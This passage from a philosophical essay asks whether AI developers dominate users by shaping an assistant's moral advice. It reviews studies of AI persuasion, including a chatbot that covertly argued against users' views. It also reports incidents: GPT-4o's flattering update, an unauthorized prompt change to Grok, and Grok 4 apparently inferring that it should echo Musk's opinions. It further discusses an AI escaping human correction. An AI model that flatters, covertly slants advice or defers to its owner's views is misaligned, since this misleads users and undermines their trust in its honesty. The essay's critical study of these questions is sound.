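The experiments on political persuasion are far larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with 19 models about 707 political issues. Models told only to "be as persuasive as you can" moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the plain instruction. For GPT-4o, one of the models tested, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

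The team compared two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the further training OpenAI had given them. The newer one moved people by 11.8 points and the older one by 8.6, so a developer's training choices can make a model considerably more persuasive even if nobody intends it. The team also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate. A developer that trained an assistant to persuade might therefore end up misrepresenting people's options, which republicans count as interference.

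More recent models still have this ability. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports contests between human persuaders and models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one contest, the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win cash prizes. The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had by then received extra coaching.

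Changing what people think is also different from changing what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had models urge people to sign real petitions, in two experiments with 14,779 participants. In the second experiment, people who had such a conversation were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. But the approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the cause. An assistant might get Maria to call a care home, or put off calling, without changing her beliefs about duty.

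All of these studies paid people to sit through a conversation on a topic the researchers had chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested conditions closer to ordinary use. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others had an unmodified chatbot, and a third group had the unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The stealth chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, or 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, since users don't have to sit through open persuasion from a chatbot.

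This result is awkward for republicans because open argument, the influence they have least reason to count as interference, was about ten times as powerful as the hidden influence that worries them. A one-point shift across millions of voters could matter in an election, but domination is a relation between the company and a particular person, and a one-point shift makes almost no difference to that person.

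Maria's situation differs from the experiment in a way that may matter. An economic policy probably doesn't come up often when people ask for recipes or help with a spreadsheet, and most people aren't asking to have their minds changed about it. Maria raises the question of her father herself, returns to it every few weeks, and wants help deciding. She would get much more exposure to any slant, at a time when she was unsure. These studies don't show whether that would make her easier to influence, because none of them tested advice about a personal decision over months.

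Telling people about a chatbot's slant only partly protects them from it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers had a chatbot try to talk people out of misconceptions after warning some of them that it was biased against their party. The warnings reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 23% to 28%.

### How often people ask for a verdict

The experiments can't show how often people let an assistant decide moral questions for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A small model screened out irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". In tests, more than 95% of the larger model's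 ratings fell within one step of a human's, which is a loose standard, since one step separates "mild" from "moderate".

Sharma and colleagues rated, among other things, "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when a user hands moral judgment over to the assistant. In a moderate case, a user might regularly ask the assistant whether she is a good person. In a severe one, she might say that she trusts only its ethical guidance. They found 7,883 conversations at one of these two levels, or about one in 190. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Problems were more common in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions.

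The users nearly always asked for these verdicts. They wanted to know whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and Claude sometimes called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users rarely pushed back. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average.

Sharma and colleagues found no case in which someone's values had demonstrably changed for the worse. Their method could hardly have found one, because it relied on users expressing regret in the same conversation, and a person whose values have shifted may see nothing to regret. The study therefore measures opportunities for influence rather than influence itself. It does show that some users already ask AI what to think, so a company that wanted to change moral views wouldn't always have to slip its opinions into conversations about something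 else.

### Whose power the experiments measured

The researchers in the persuasion experiments steered the chatbots on purpose. Lyu and colleagues, for example, used OpenAI's model as a business customer would and wrote the moral instructions themselves. Strictly speaking, they demonstrated the power of whoever writes the instructions. A chain of care homes that built an advice app on another company's model would also have that power over Maria.

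The developer can do everything such a customer can, and more, because it also trains the model and decides what customers may use it for. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked models to argue for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans. Several models could raise belief in a conspiracy as well as lower it, but GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote one. A developer can therefore deny customers such as the care-home chain a kind of influence over users that it could still use itself.

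There is still fairly little evidence of this power over moral views in particular. Lyu and Teng's teams studied a few hundred people in total, using models that are now well behind the best. Newer models can probably argue at least as well, judging by the contests with debaters, though some may be harder to misuse. I think a developer that tried could probably change many users' verdicts on a question they had brought to the assistant, at least for a few weeks. There is no good evidence yet that it could remake someone's whole sense of right and wrong without her noticing.

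None of this is evidence that a developer *has* used the capacity. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policies with models from six companies, without telling the models to persuade anyone. About 44% of those who discussed the policies said the conversation had changed their views. If one company had been using its model to promote its own views, that model should have changed people's views differently from the others, but the researchers found no significant overall differences between models. The changes also tended to go in the same direction as those in deliberative polls, where citizens hear from experts and discuss an issue with one another. These findings are somewhat reassuring about the companies' conduct, although they would not reveal a slant that all six shared.

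Researchers have found that models tend to lean left when they answer political questionnaires. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) confirms this for six models under the usual test prompts, but suggests that the lean partly reflects the models' guess about who is asking. When asked which answer the questioner wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. The lean could still influence users, but it is weak evidence that any company chose it.

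## Who holds this power, and what already checks it?

Most republican theorists call a power domination only if someone holds it. If a model leans to the left and nobody at the company wanted it to, users can complain about a defect, but they may not be dominated. In Maria's case, the holder could be the company, the people who run it, any business that builds on its model, or the model itself. There may also be no particular holder, because a whole industry pushes her in roughly the same direction.

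A thought experiment of Lovett's shows why, on the standard theory, domination requires an agent. A few masters keep a large group of slaves on an island, and one day the masters repent and leave for good. The former slaves may go hungry for years because of what slavery did to them, but to be dominated is to live at the mercy of someone else's will, and hunger has no will. Since nobody can order them about any more, Lovett thinks that nobody dominates them.

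### The company, its executives and its customers

The company is the most obvious holder of this power. It decides how to train the model, what to put in the system prompt and when to release a new version, and it keeps these powers even when its staff change. But a company acts through people, and a few of them have far more say than the rest. Hamilton stresses the power of technology executives, who answer to hardly anyone outside their companies. Mark Zuckerberg turned down proposals that might have limited inflammatory posts on Facebook because he feared they would hurt its profits, and Elon Musk agreed to censor some content on X before a Turkish election. If someone with that much control runs the company behind Maria's assistant, she depends on one person's views. If the company were then sold, she could become dependent on someone else's views without seeing any change on her screen.

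A rogue employee is a harder case. Suppose an engineer rewrites a model's system prompt without permission, as the AI company xAI says an employee did in 2025. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, argues that a man who points a gun at a woman doesn't necessarily dominate her. If any passer-by would stop him and the courts would punish him, he has only a temporary opportunity. He does dominate her if their society lets men get away with attacking women, because his power then outlasts the encounter. Pettit and Lovett think he dominates her in both cases. On Gädeke's view, the engineer is like the mugger who would be stopped and punished, since the company can find and dismiss him. The company has lasting power, because law and custom let it set its model's opinions more or less as it likes.

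The care-home chain also has power over Maria through its advice app, but only as long as the developer allows it. Hamilton recounts that Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot that would stand for mayor, and that OpenAI ended the campaign by cutting off his access. So Maria can have two masters at once. The developer's power to overrule the care-home chain may protect her, but only if the developer chooses to use it.

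### Could the model be the master?

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) argues that AI systems can hold power themselves. On Lazar's rough test, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could have acted otherwise, and is not under anyone else's effective control. A system can pass this test without being conscious or morally responsible, and Lazar thinks assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clearly pass it.

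The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies this idea to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at almost everything. Many people who worry about superintelligence hope to make it friendly, but Sparrow argues that people living under a friendly one would be like the pets of a kind owner. On this view, power is compatible with freedom only if its holder has to listen to objections and the people who object can stop it when the answer doesn't satisfy them. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Even if engineers tried to guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone, Sparrow argues, people would still depend on what it wants as long as it could harm them if it wanted to. Only a machine that was incapable of wanting to harm them would leave them free. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build one, and adds that a machine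 with a fixed idea of human interests might have the wrong idea.

Sparrow's argument is a good one about a machine that nobody can switch off, but the developer of Maria's assistant can retrain or withdraw it. When OpenAI released a bad version of its model in 2025, it withdrew the update within days, which suggests that Lazar is too quick to conclude that ChatGPT escapes its maker's control. OpenAI can't foresee everything the model will write, but slaves are subject to their owner even when he can't foresee everything his overseer will do. For now, the master in Maria's case is human, though Sparrow's argument would apply directly if developers lost the ability to correct their models.

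### Slants that nobody intended

Pettit thinks dominators must know about their power. Gädeke illustrates this with a park visitor who doesn't realize he has a gun in his bag and so, on Pettit's account, dominates nobody. Similarly, a company that doesn't know its model favors family duty isn't dominating anyone through that slant, although it can still add another slant on purpose.

But once an audit has revealed the slant, the company can no longer plead ignorance, and keeping the slant is a decision. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, counts choosing not to help someone reach a goal, when one has the means to, as interference. This would cover a company that leaves a known slant alone. Pettit's list of interferences (removing, replacing and misrepresenting options) doesn't obviously cover omissions. Still, a company that keeps presenting advice as balanced when it knows the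 advice is slanted is at least close to misrepresenting it.

Some republicans, who call themselves radical, don't think domination should depend entirely on what a particular agent knows or wants. Hoeksema, who applies their ideas to digital platforms, accepts that companies can dominate but wants republicans to look first at what makes the companies so powerful. For example, investors accept years of losses so that companies can grow, and a few firms control data and computers that everyone else needs. Hoeksema also borrows Michael Thompson's idea of *constitutive domination*, which is power over the norms and values that people use to judge things. It works through habit and may not target any specific choice. This idea covers the slow change in Maria's own standards, which Pettit's theory leaves out.

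It is hard to say how constitutive domination differs from an ordinary upbringing. Thompson answers that under domination, a select group at the top of a hierarchy shapes the norms in its own interest. By that standard, many unintended slants won't count as domination. A political lean that earns the company nothing is probably just a defect. A habit of telling users they are right is more suspicious, even if nobody planned it, because it keeps users subscribing and gives the company little reason to look for the problem.

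Gädeke offers a narrower way to bring in structures. People suffer *systemic domination* when social norms deny them the standing to challenge how others treat them, even if they have no particular master. Countless "peripheral agents" sustain such norms without dominating anyone themselves. Suppose the assistant has learned from its training text to assume that daughters look after aging parents, so it advises Maria to cut her hours at work and her brother to hire help. Nobody at the company chose this, but on Gädeke's account it could be part of the systemic domination of women, with the company as one of the peripheral agents. A slant toward duty that affected sons and daughters alike wouldn't count as systemic domination, because it wouldn't lower anyone's standing.

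Gädeke's account doesn't cover a market in which several companies all give Maria similar advice. Alex Gourevitch describes a similar situation in labor markets, where workers who own nothing can leave any particular employer but have to work for somebody. Gourevitch thinks the owners as a group then dominate them, regardless of how much power any single employer has. The comparison with assistants is weak for now, because nobody has to ask an AI about her father.

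### Systems that people can't refuse

Maas's main argument is about AI that people can't avoid. Hospitals, banks, courts and benefit offices increasingly use it to help decide who gets what, and people need these institutions in order to exercise their basic liberties. Someone who doesn't get medical treatment, for instance, may be unable to look for a job. Maas cites a system for predicting health needs that consistently underestimated Black patients' needs, so they missed out on care. People usually can't find out how such a system reached its result or make anyone change it. Maas concludes that the "shapers" of these systems, who develop and deploy them, dominate the "affected". Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, adds that better explanations wouldn't be enough, since a dictator can explain every decision and still do as he pleases.

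Maas blames this on an economic order that leaves companies fairly free to release new technology before there are proper rules for it. Maas prefers this explanation to blaming individual firms, or the racism and sexism that make the errors fall hardest on certain groups, because it also explains why everyone else is vulnerable. If Maas is right, making a single system more transparent won't help much. But an economic order is not an agent, so it can't dominate anyone in the sense Maas starts from. It would be safer to say that the order *allows* developers to dominate people, which is what standard republicans already say about structures.

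Much of this doesn't apply to Maria. A benefits system can refuse her money, but an assistant can only talk to her, and she can close the app. As with the benefits system, though, she can't see why it answered as it did or get anyone to reconsider. The difference would shrink if her local council used the same assistant to assess her father and recommend a placement. She would then have to deal with its view of family duty whether or not she had asked for it.

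Advertising and social media are closer to Maria's situation, since they can influence what people think without deciding anything for them. Hamilton gives two reasons why people can't escape that influence by opting out. The first is that avoiding Google's data collection would mean giving up most of the internet, even for work. This doesn't yet apply to moral advice from an assistant, which Maria could easily do without. The second is that people who leave a platform still live with the politicians and laws that its remaining users vote for. Similarly, if Maria's brother, her aunt and her father's social worker all consult the same assistant, she may find them all surer of what a daughter owes, even if she never uses it herself.

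Assistants are also harder to monitor than feeds. A feed mostly ranks posts and videos that other people can look up, whereas the assistant writes Maria a private answer that nobody else reads.

### How many people it reaches

More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and over 100 million of them pay for it, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites a Bloomberg report from December 2026. Earlier that year, when ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users, OpenAI said people spent four times as long on it as on all other AI apps combined.

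Lazar suggests measuring power by its degree (how much the holder can do to someone), its scope (how much of that person's life it covers) and its concentration (how many people are subject to it). OpenAI's power over any one user's moral views is probably modest in degree, judging by the experiments so far. But it is wide in scope, because people ask ChatGPT about almost everything, and it is extremely concentrated. Lazar points out that a power which barely affects any individual can still have a large effect on a population. If a change of emphasis altered the views of one weekly user in a hundred, that would be 12 million people.

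### Can users just leave?

The obvious reply is that Maria can switch to another assistant. Taylor (2013), in *Market Freedom as Antipower*, gives the best republican defense of that reply. Taylor starts from a town with a single employer, and mentions the Anaconda Copper Mining Company, which dominated the labor market of Butte, Montana. Workers with nowhere else to go have to put up with their managers' whims, which in early industry could mean anything from missed lunch breaks to beatings. If other employers compete for them, they can leave. Taylor concludes that republicans should want competitive markets for the same reason they want the rule of law, because both protect people from arbitrary power. On this view, even a worker whose boss may fire her without cause is not dominated if she can easily get a similar job.

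Taylor thinks Pettit should be more enthusiastic about markets. Pettit approves of Adam Smith's idea that markets can free people from dependence, and favors laws against monopolies, but recommends only "complacency" about market exchange. Unlike a libertarian, Taylor wants the state to keep markets competitive and to support people generously when they lose their jobs.

Maria is much better placed than a miner in Butte, because several companies offer capable assistants, often for free, and she could switch to another one tonight. She would have to explain her father's situation again, but that is only a minor inconvenience. ChatGPT's lead doesn't make it a monopoly. According to CTV News, several American media outlets reported that OpenAI had expected to reach a billion users earlier in 2026 but faced more competition.

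It is less clear that she would find a real alternative. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences between six companies' models, and if those models share a slant, switching between them won't help her avoid it. In a similar case, Taylor describes hospitals that have kept nurses' pay down through collusion, sometimes tacit, so a nurse who moves to another hospital finds much the same wages. Developers that train on similar text and copy one another's methods could converge on similar moral advice without colluding, even tacitly.

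The biggest weakness of exit is that Maria has to notice a reason to leave. A miner knows when the company has cut his wages, and Smith's customers can tell when the bread is stale, but Maria can't tell from a thoughtful answer about her father whether the company has changed what the assistant emphasizes. Competition makes companies improve what customers can judge, and moral balance is very hard to judge from one conversation.

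Competition could even make things worse. Users gave above-average approval to the conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as risky, so a company that competes for approval may end up with an assistant that agrees with people too much. If Maria feels guilty, the assistant might tell her she is right to, and she might prefer it to a rival that disagreed.

Maria's departure also won't put much pressure on the company. Smith observed that a tradesman with a thousand customers doesn't absolutely depend on any one of them. He saw this as good for the tradesman, but it also means that a company with 1.2 billion users can ignore one who leaves. Maria may escape the company's influence, but to change its conduct she needs a great many others to leave too, or at least to complain in public.

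### What happened when models suddenly changed

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and ChatGPT began to flatter people. It praised terrible ideas and, by the company's own account, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users soon posted examples online. OpenAI adjusted the system prompt on April 27 and began to withdraw the update on April 28. It later explained that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Before the release, some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its test scores were good and users in a small trial seemed to like it.

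Grok, the xAI assistant that answers questions on X, has changed more alarmingly. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated topics such as baseball. Users noticed within hours. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt, said it would tighten its review of such changes, and started publishing Grok's prompts. In July the company itself told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, and Grok soon praised Hitler. After a public outcry, xAI removed that instruction and apologized. A Turkish court also intervened, but to block posts that insulted President Erdoğan.

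The same month, people who asked the new Grok 4 for its opinion on controversial subjects, such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, could see from the searches the app displayed that it sometimes looked for Musk's opinion first. xAI said that the model had inferred on its own that it should align with the company, and changed the prompt. If so, nobody at xAI interfered with anyone, since nobody intended the result, but users who wanted an independent opinion could still have ended up with Musk's.

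In all of these cases users noticed the problem, and the pressure on the companies came mostly from bad publicity. Publicity is a real check, and it works fast. Pettit accepts that protection against the powerful can take informal forms, including pressure from social movements. But the bad publicity in May didn't stop xAI from getting into worse trouble two months later, and public pressure only works on changes that people can see. Praise for Hitler is easy to see, but if an assistant mentioned Maria's exhaustion in the last line instead of the first, she would have no screenshot worth posting. Nobody knows how many changes of that kind companies have made, because only the ones that people notice become public.

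### Law and self-restraint

The law already forbids some of what a developer might do to Maria. Consumer protection law in many countries prohibits companies from deceiving their customers. The European Union's AI Act bans AI that uses deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. If a home-care firm secretly paid the developer to frighten people away from care homes, and a regulator found out, the developer could be in serious trouble. But Maria would struggle to prove wrongdoing if every sentence in the assistant's answer was true, particularly as the evidence of what the developer intended would be on its own computers. These rules also don't require the developer to tell her that it has changed how much weight the assistant gives to family duty.

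Hamilton doubts that national governments can keep up, because technology companies operate across borders, move quickly and keep much of their work secret. In practice, the companies often regulate themselves. Facebook, for example, set up a board, which some people called its "Supreme Court", to help decide what users may post. Maas sees a similar weakness in the AI Act, which tells companies to involve outside stakeholders in some decisions only "when relevant" or "where appropriate". That leaves a lot to the companies' judgment. Maas compares the stakeholders to the subjects of a benevolent dictator, because a company consults them only when it wants to.

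Republicans shouldn't dismiss self-restraint entirely. On Lovett's procedural view, a rule that reliably constrained the company would count as control, even if the company wrote it. The GPT-4o episode suggests that such rules aren't yet reliable. OpenAI's testers had doubts, but the company could release the update anyway. Afterward it promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, but it can still change that policy.

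## Does power that is never used make anyone less free?

Suppose that the company behind Maria's assistant keeps every promise it has made. In thirty years it never slants an answer, and nobody on its staff even suggests doing so. If nothing outside the company could have stopped it from slanting answers, republicans will say that it dominated her the whole time. Pettit points out that one can complain about domination without accusing the dominator of wrongdoing, and that the right party to complain to may be the state, which could have protected Maria and didn't. But many philosophers deny that she has anything to complain about, or at least that she has lost any freedom.

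### A small risk from an unchecked company

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that people are unfree to do something only if they are prevented from doing it, and that unused power matters only because its holder may use it. Carter's *Social Power and Negative Freedom* (2007) gives the example of a walled garden. If the wall is too high to climb, the owner's neighbor isn't free to enter. If the owner opens a door in the wall and credibly threatens to kill the neighbor for walking through it, the neighbor is free to enter, though it would be unwise. Carter's reason is that threats, like offers, work by making one option look better than another. An offer of $10,000 for not parking in a certain space will normally keep a driver away more reliably than a $10 fine, and it would be odd to say that the offer makes the driver less free.

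On this view, it isn't obvious how the kindly master makes his slaves less free. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, sets out Carter and Kramer's answer that the master would interfere if a slave stopped being deferential. Carter adds that when people live under such power, "the probability of their suffering constraints is always greater", other things being equal. Whether the slave is unfree then becomes an empirical question, as does whether democracy promotes freedom better than fascism. Carter and Kramer accept both implications.

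Maria doesn't have to defer to anyone, since the company treats her the same however she behaves. So on their view, she can lose freedom only through the chance that the company will interfere. If any deliberate slant counts as interference, which is more than Carter would grant, two invented companies show how far this is from the republican view. Nobody checks the first company, but its managers are scrupulous, and the chance that it slants its model in a given year is 2%. Outside auditors check the second company, whose managers would love to spread their moral views, and its yearly chance is 5%. If these chances stay the same for ten years, Maria has an 18% chance of meeting a slant at some point with the unchecked company and a 40% chance with the checked one. If only probability matters, she is freer with the unchecked company.

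A republican would want to know where the percentages come from. They might break down like this:

| | Unchecked company | Checked company |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it wants to slant the model this year | 2% | 50% |
| Chance that it succeeds if it wants to | 100% | 10% |
| Chance of a slant this year | 2% | 5% |

Lovett and Pettit deny that republicans ignore probability. They want non-interference to be as probable as possible in each scenario, including the one in which the powerful party turns hostile, however unlikely that is. So they would look at the middle row, where the unchecked company does far worse. If a new owner made it as keen to spread its views as its rival, its yearly chance of a slant would rise from 2% to 50%, while the rival's would stay at 5%.

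Carter could reply that a good estimate already includes the chance of a sale, a change of heart and everything else that might go wrong, so if the 2% is a good estimate, Maria has nothing further to fear. This seems right, and it defeats one popular argument for republicanism, that goodwill may not last. In practice, though, nobody can estimate a company's future wishes to within a few percentage points. Auditors are much easier to test, by planting slanted answers and counting how many they catch. Even someone who cares only about probability might therefore prefer the checked company, because its 5% is better founded than its rival's 2%.

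Pettit's own reply doesn't depend on this uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on republicanism explains that republicans care how interference is made unlikely. Old books known as mirrors for princes taught rulers to be good, but republicans would rather reduce a ruler's power or his subjects' dependence on him. In the 2026 paper, Pettit says that someone under another's power has two grounds for concern: the chance that the other will use the power, and the power itself. The first concern shrinks as the chance shrinks, while the second stays the same however small the chance becomes. This clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it, because Carter and Kramer deny that the power is a separate ground for concern.

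Most people think slaves are unfree even if their master is certain never to touch them, which is supposed to show that unused power takes freedom away. But Goldwater argues that a master who doesn't interfere with his slaves is as impossible as a cell that doesn't interfere with its prisoner. The walls restrict a prisoner even if he sits still all day, and a law restricts even people who never break it. Similarly, a law that lets owners recover runaways closes off an option even when nobody runs. If Goldwater is right, slaves suffer actual interference all the time, so their case doesn't prove that unused power takes freedom away. It also supports a complaint about AI developers less than it seemed to, because Maria can close the app for good and no law will force her back.

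A republican doesn't have to advise Maria to choose the checked company. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a community could regulate its members' lives in every detail under strict public rules that gave nobody arbitrary power, and most people would still hate to live there. Republicans therefore have good reason to value non-interference too, though they disagree about how much. A republican could sensibly tell Maria to use the unchecked company this year and campaign for someone to check it.

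### Could anyone be free of unused power?

In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) argues that if unused power makes people unfree, nobody can ever be free. He starts from the republican demand that the state check private power and the people check the state. Citizens can overthrow a government only by acting together, and they must have this power before they organize, or the government would have nothing to fear from them. Simpson compares them to holidaymakers on a beach who can save a swimmer by forming a chain, even though they haven't linked arms yet.

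But if the people have a joint power before they organize, so do other groups. Simpson imagines a slave with three benevolent masters, none of them strong enough to interfere alone, though any two could do it together. Only their own goodwill restrains them, and republicans don't accept goodwill as a check, so republicans have to say that the masters dominate the slave. Everyone else is in much the same position, because there are always people nearby who could overpower them by joining forces. Calling on more people for protection doesn't help, since the protectors could join forces too. Simpson concludes that freedom must rest partly on civic virtue, and that republicans should give up the demand for external checks on everyone. Maria would then have to rely at least partly on the good character of the people who run the company.

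Lovett and Pettit reply that most groups don't have the power Simpson attributes to them. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening, past the homes of many people, any two of whom could successfully attack her. Two neighbors who wanted to attack her couldn't act together unless each knew that the other wanted to, and knew that the other knew. They would also need to share a plan, for example about where to wait for her. In a healthy society it is risky to ask a neighbor to join in an assault, so they will probably never find out about each other. Lovett and Pettit call such people a merely potential team. A capable team, which lacks only the wish to interfere, does dominate people. Their example is a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, where the white customers all know that if one of them orders a Black customer out, the rest will back him up.

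The same test explains how citizens can check a government without dominating one another. In a robust democracy, people who protest against an abuse of the constitution can count on others to support them, but someone who tried to raise a mob against a random individual could expect condemnation. Pettit now distinguishes groups that can make new plans from groups that can only carry out existing ones. A local council can work out what to do about whatever danger comes up, so it belongs to the first kind. Pettit thinks the people in a democracy belong to the second, like drivers, who can jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but can't jointly attack cyclists, because the rules include no plan for that.

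This is a good answer to the claim that freedom is impossible, but it has a weakness. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave might reasonably fear three kindly masters who have no plan, since they could easily make one. But they attribute this fear to the probability that the masters will become a capable team, not to domination. So where a group hasn't yet formed, republicans reason much as Carter and Kramer do. The line between having a plan and not having one also seems to matter too much in their account, since two masters who could agree on a plan in one conversation are hardly less of a threat than two who already have.

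A developer is well past that boundary, because it already has the managers, meetings and software it needs to change its model and would only have to want to. A dozen engineers who wanted to slant the assistant behind their managers' backs would first have to find one another, and each approach to a colleague could get them fired. As long as that is true, they are like the would-be attackers in the park. But if everyone on the team shared a moral outlook and knew that the others shared it, any of them could start to tilt the training data and count on the rest to let it pass. They would then be more like the customers in the café.

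Several developers could also act together to push the same view of family duty on all their users, but they would need to agree on that view and trust one another not to expose the plan. Without such an understanding, they don't dominate Maria as a group by Lovett and Pettit's test, although the company whose assistant she uses may still dominate her by itself. But there are only a few leading developers, and they could reach an understanding far more easily than strangers in a park. Lovett and Pettit say that governments can protect people from such groups by making it harder for them to cooperate. Competition law already makes it harder for companies to fix prices, but legislators didn't write it with moral advice in mind.

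Simpson is still right that checks have to end somewhere. Auditors could collude with the company they inspect, and regulators could ignore wrongdoing, so at some point Maria depends on somebody's integrity. But Simpson also denies that any arrangement can make this kind of domination less severe, which is hard to believe about a developer. If auditors, a regulator and the press all check a company's AI for slant, many more people have to fail at once for the slant to reach users than if nobody checks.

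Simpson also suggests that machines may one day give people protection that doesn't depend on anyone's will. An assistant that refused to deceive its users would not provide that protection as long as the company could retrain it to stop refusing.

### Inferiority instead of unfreedom

Simpson has some sympathy with critics who think the real trouble with having a master is being his subordinate. Niko Kolodny defended this idea at length in a 2023 book, and Pettit's 2026 paper replies to it. Kolodny thinks everyone has a claim not to stand in a "relation of inferiority" to another person. One person can be inferior to another by being under the other's power, by having less power over third parties, or by getting less respect for no good reason. Kolodny finds such relations less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, when something tempers them, for example when they are brief, easy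 to escape or limited to one part of life.

Republicans and Kolodny both start from slavery and caste, but Kolodny thinks inferiority better explains what is wrong with these systems. In Kolodny's view, republicans worry about a "counterfactual world" in which the master behaves badly, when they should worry about how people stand toward each other in the actual world.

Pettit answers that this confuses two kinds of possibility. It is possible *for* the company behind Maria's assistant to slant the model tonight, while it is only possible *that* an unknown startup will one day be able to do the same. Only the company dominates her, because it has that power now, whether or not it uses it, just as a gun can be loaded without being fired. She has reason to worry about the startup only to the extent that it is likely to gain such power. Pettit also thinks that people in servitude have complained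 mainly about being at their masters' mercy, and only secondarily about their rank.

The two views disagree about cases where the powerful mean well. As Pettit reads Kolodny, nobody is subordinate to anyone unless the difference in power registers with them, either because the stronger party uses the power or welcomes having it, or because the weaker party submits out of fear or gratitude. Either party could then end the subordination by a change of attitude. Pettit's example is the marriage of Torvald and Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If Torvald had only goodwill toward Nora and regretted his legal power over her, Kolodny would have to say that her problem was solved, while a republican would say that Torvald still dominated her. Pettit adds that if defiance is enough to end subordination, Nora may be partly to blame for her own, which is a strange conclusion. But Kolodny also wants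 the state to protect people in marriage and at work, so in practice the two views would often support the same laws.

On Kolodny's view, Maria has little to complain about. A company can't be her superior, because only individual people can rank above or below one another. Its chief executive could be, but Maria never deals with the chief executive, rarely thinks about the company, and could easily leave. Suppose she reads an article about how developers set their models' values, and feels grateful that her assistant's developer has been fair. Kolodny counts gratitude that power has not been used as a form of submission, so by this standard reading the article has helped to make her a subordinate. Pettit would say that she only learned about a power the company already had. His description is more natural, and it suits a business whose users mostly don't know who decides what their assistants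 will say.

Still, Kolodny's account covers unequal influence, which Pettit's leaves out. A chief executive who can adjust what an assistant says about right and wrong may affect the views of hundreds of millions of people, while Maria can affect those of her brother and a few friends. Good auditing might stop the executive from misleading anyone, but this inequality would remain. Some people who dislike the power of AI executives may be objecting to the inequality, so republican checks wouldn't satisfy them.

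The two complaints are compatible. Pettit quotes Jake Zuehl's remark that "lots of things are wrong" with slavery and caste, so each side may have found a real wrong in the same examples.

### Teachers, newspapers and search engines

If unchecked influence over what people believe is enough for domination, republicans must also object to many people besides AI developers. A teacher can favor one side of every argument in front of thirty children. A newspaper's owner can replace the editor at will, and a search company can move a page from the top of its results to the bottom without telling anyone.

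Some of these cases are easy. Open argument isn't interference, and Pettit doesn't think people need protection against trivial interference. He also accepts that social norms or the prospect of disgrace can be enough to restrain the powerful. A teacher who lied to a class about care homes would have to reckon with pupils who talk to their parents, colleagues, and whoever sets the exams. So teachers have a lot of influence but usually little uncontrolled power.

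Newspapers are a more awkward case for republicans. Suppose one man owns the only paper in town and could use it to mislead readers about matters that affect their lives. A republican should probably accept that he dominates them to some degree, rather than look for a reason to excuse him. If newspaper owners really do have too much power, it is no objection to the theory that it applies to them, as long as it can distinguish a mild case from a serious one.

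Scale doesn't distinguish them very well, since the largest search engines have huge audiences too. Scale also adds little to the company's power over Maria herself, which would be about as great if she were its only customer. Scale mainly affects how urgently the public should deal with the problem.

Privacy matters more, because it affects whether anything controls the power. A critic can read a newspaper's page years later, but can't read Maria's private conversations.

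The assistant knows about Maria's guilt and could tailor its advice to play on it, but appeals to people's own values did relatively badly in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' experiment. Tailoring may matter more because it makes a slant harder to detect. If Maria and a neighbor find that the assistant gave them different advice, she will naturally assume that it was responding to the differences between their fathers.

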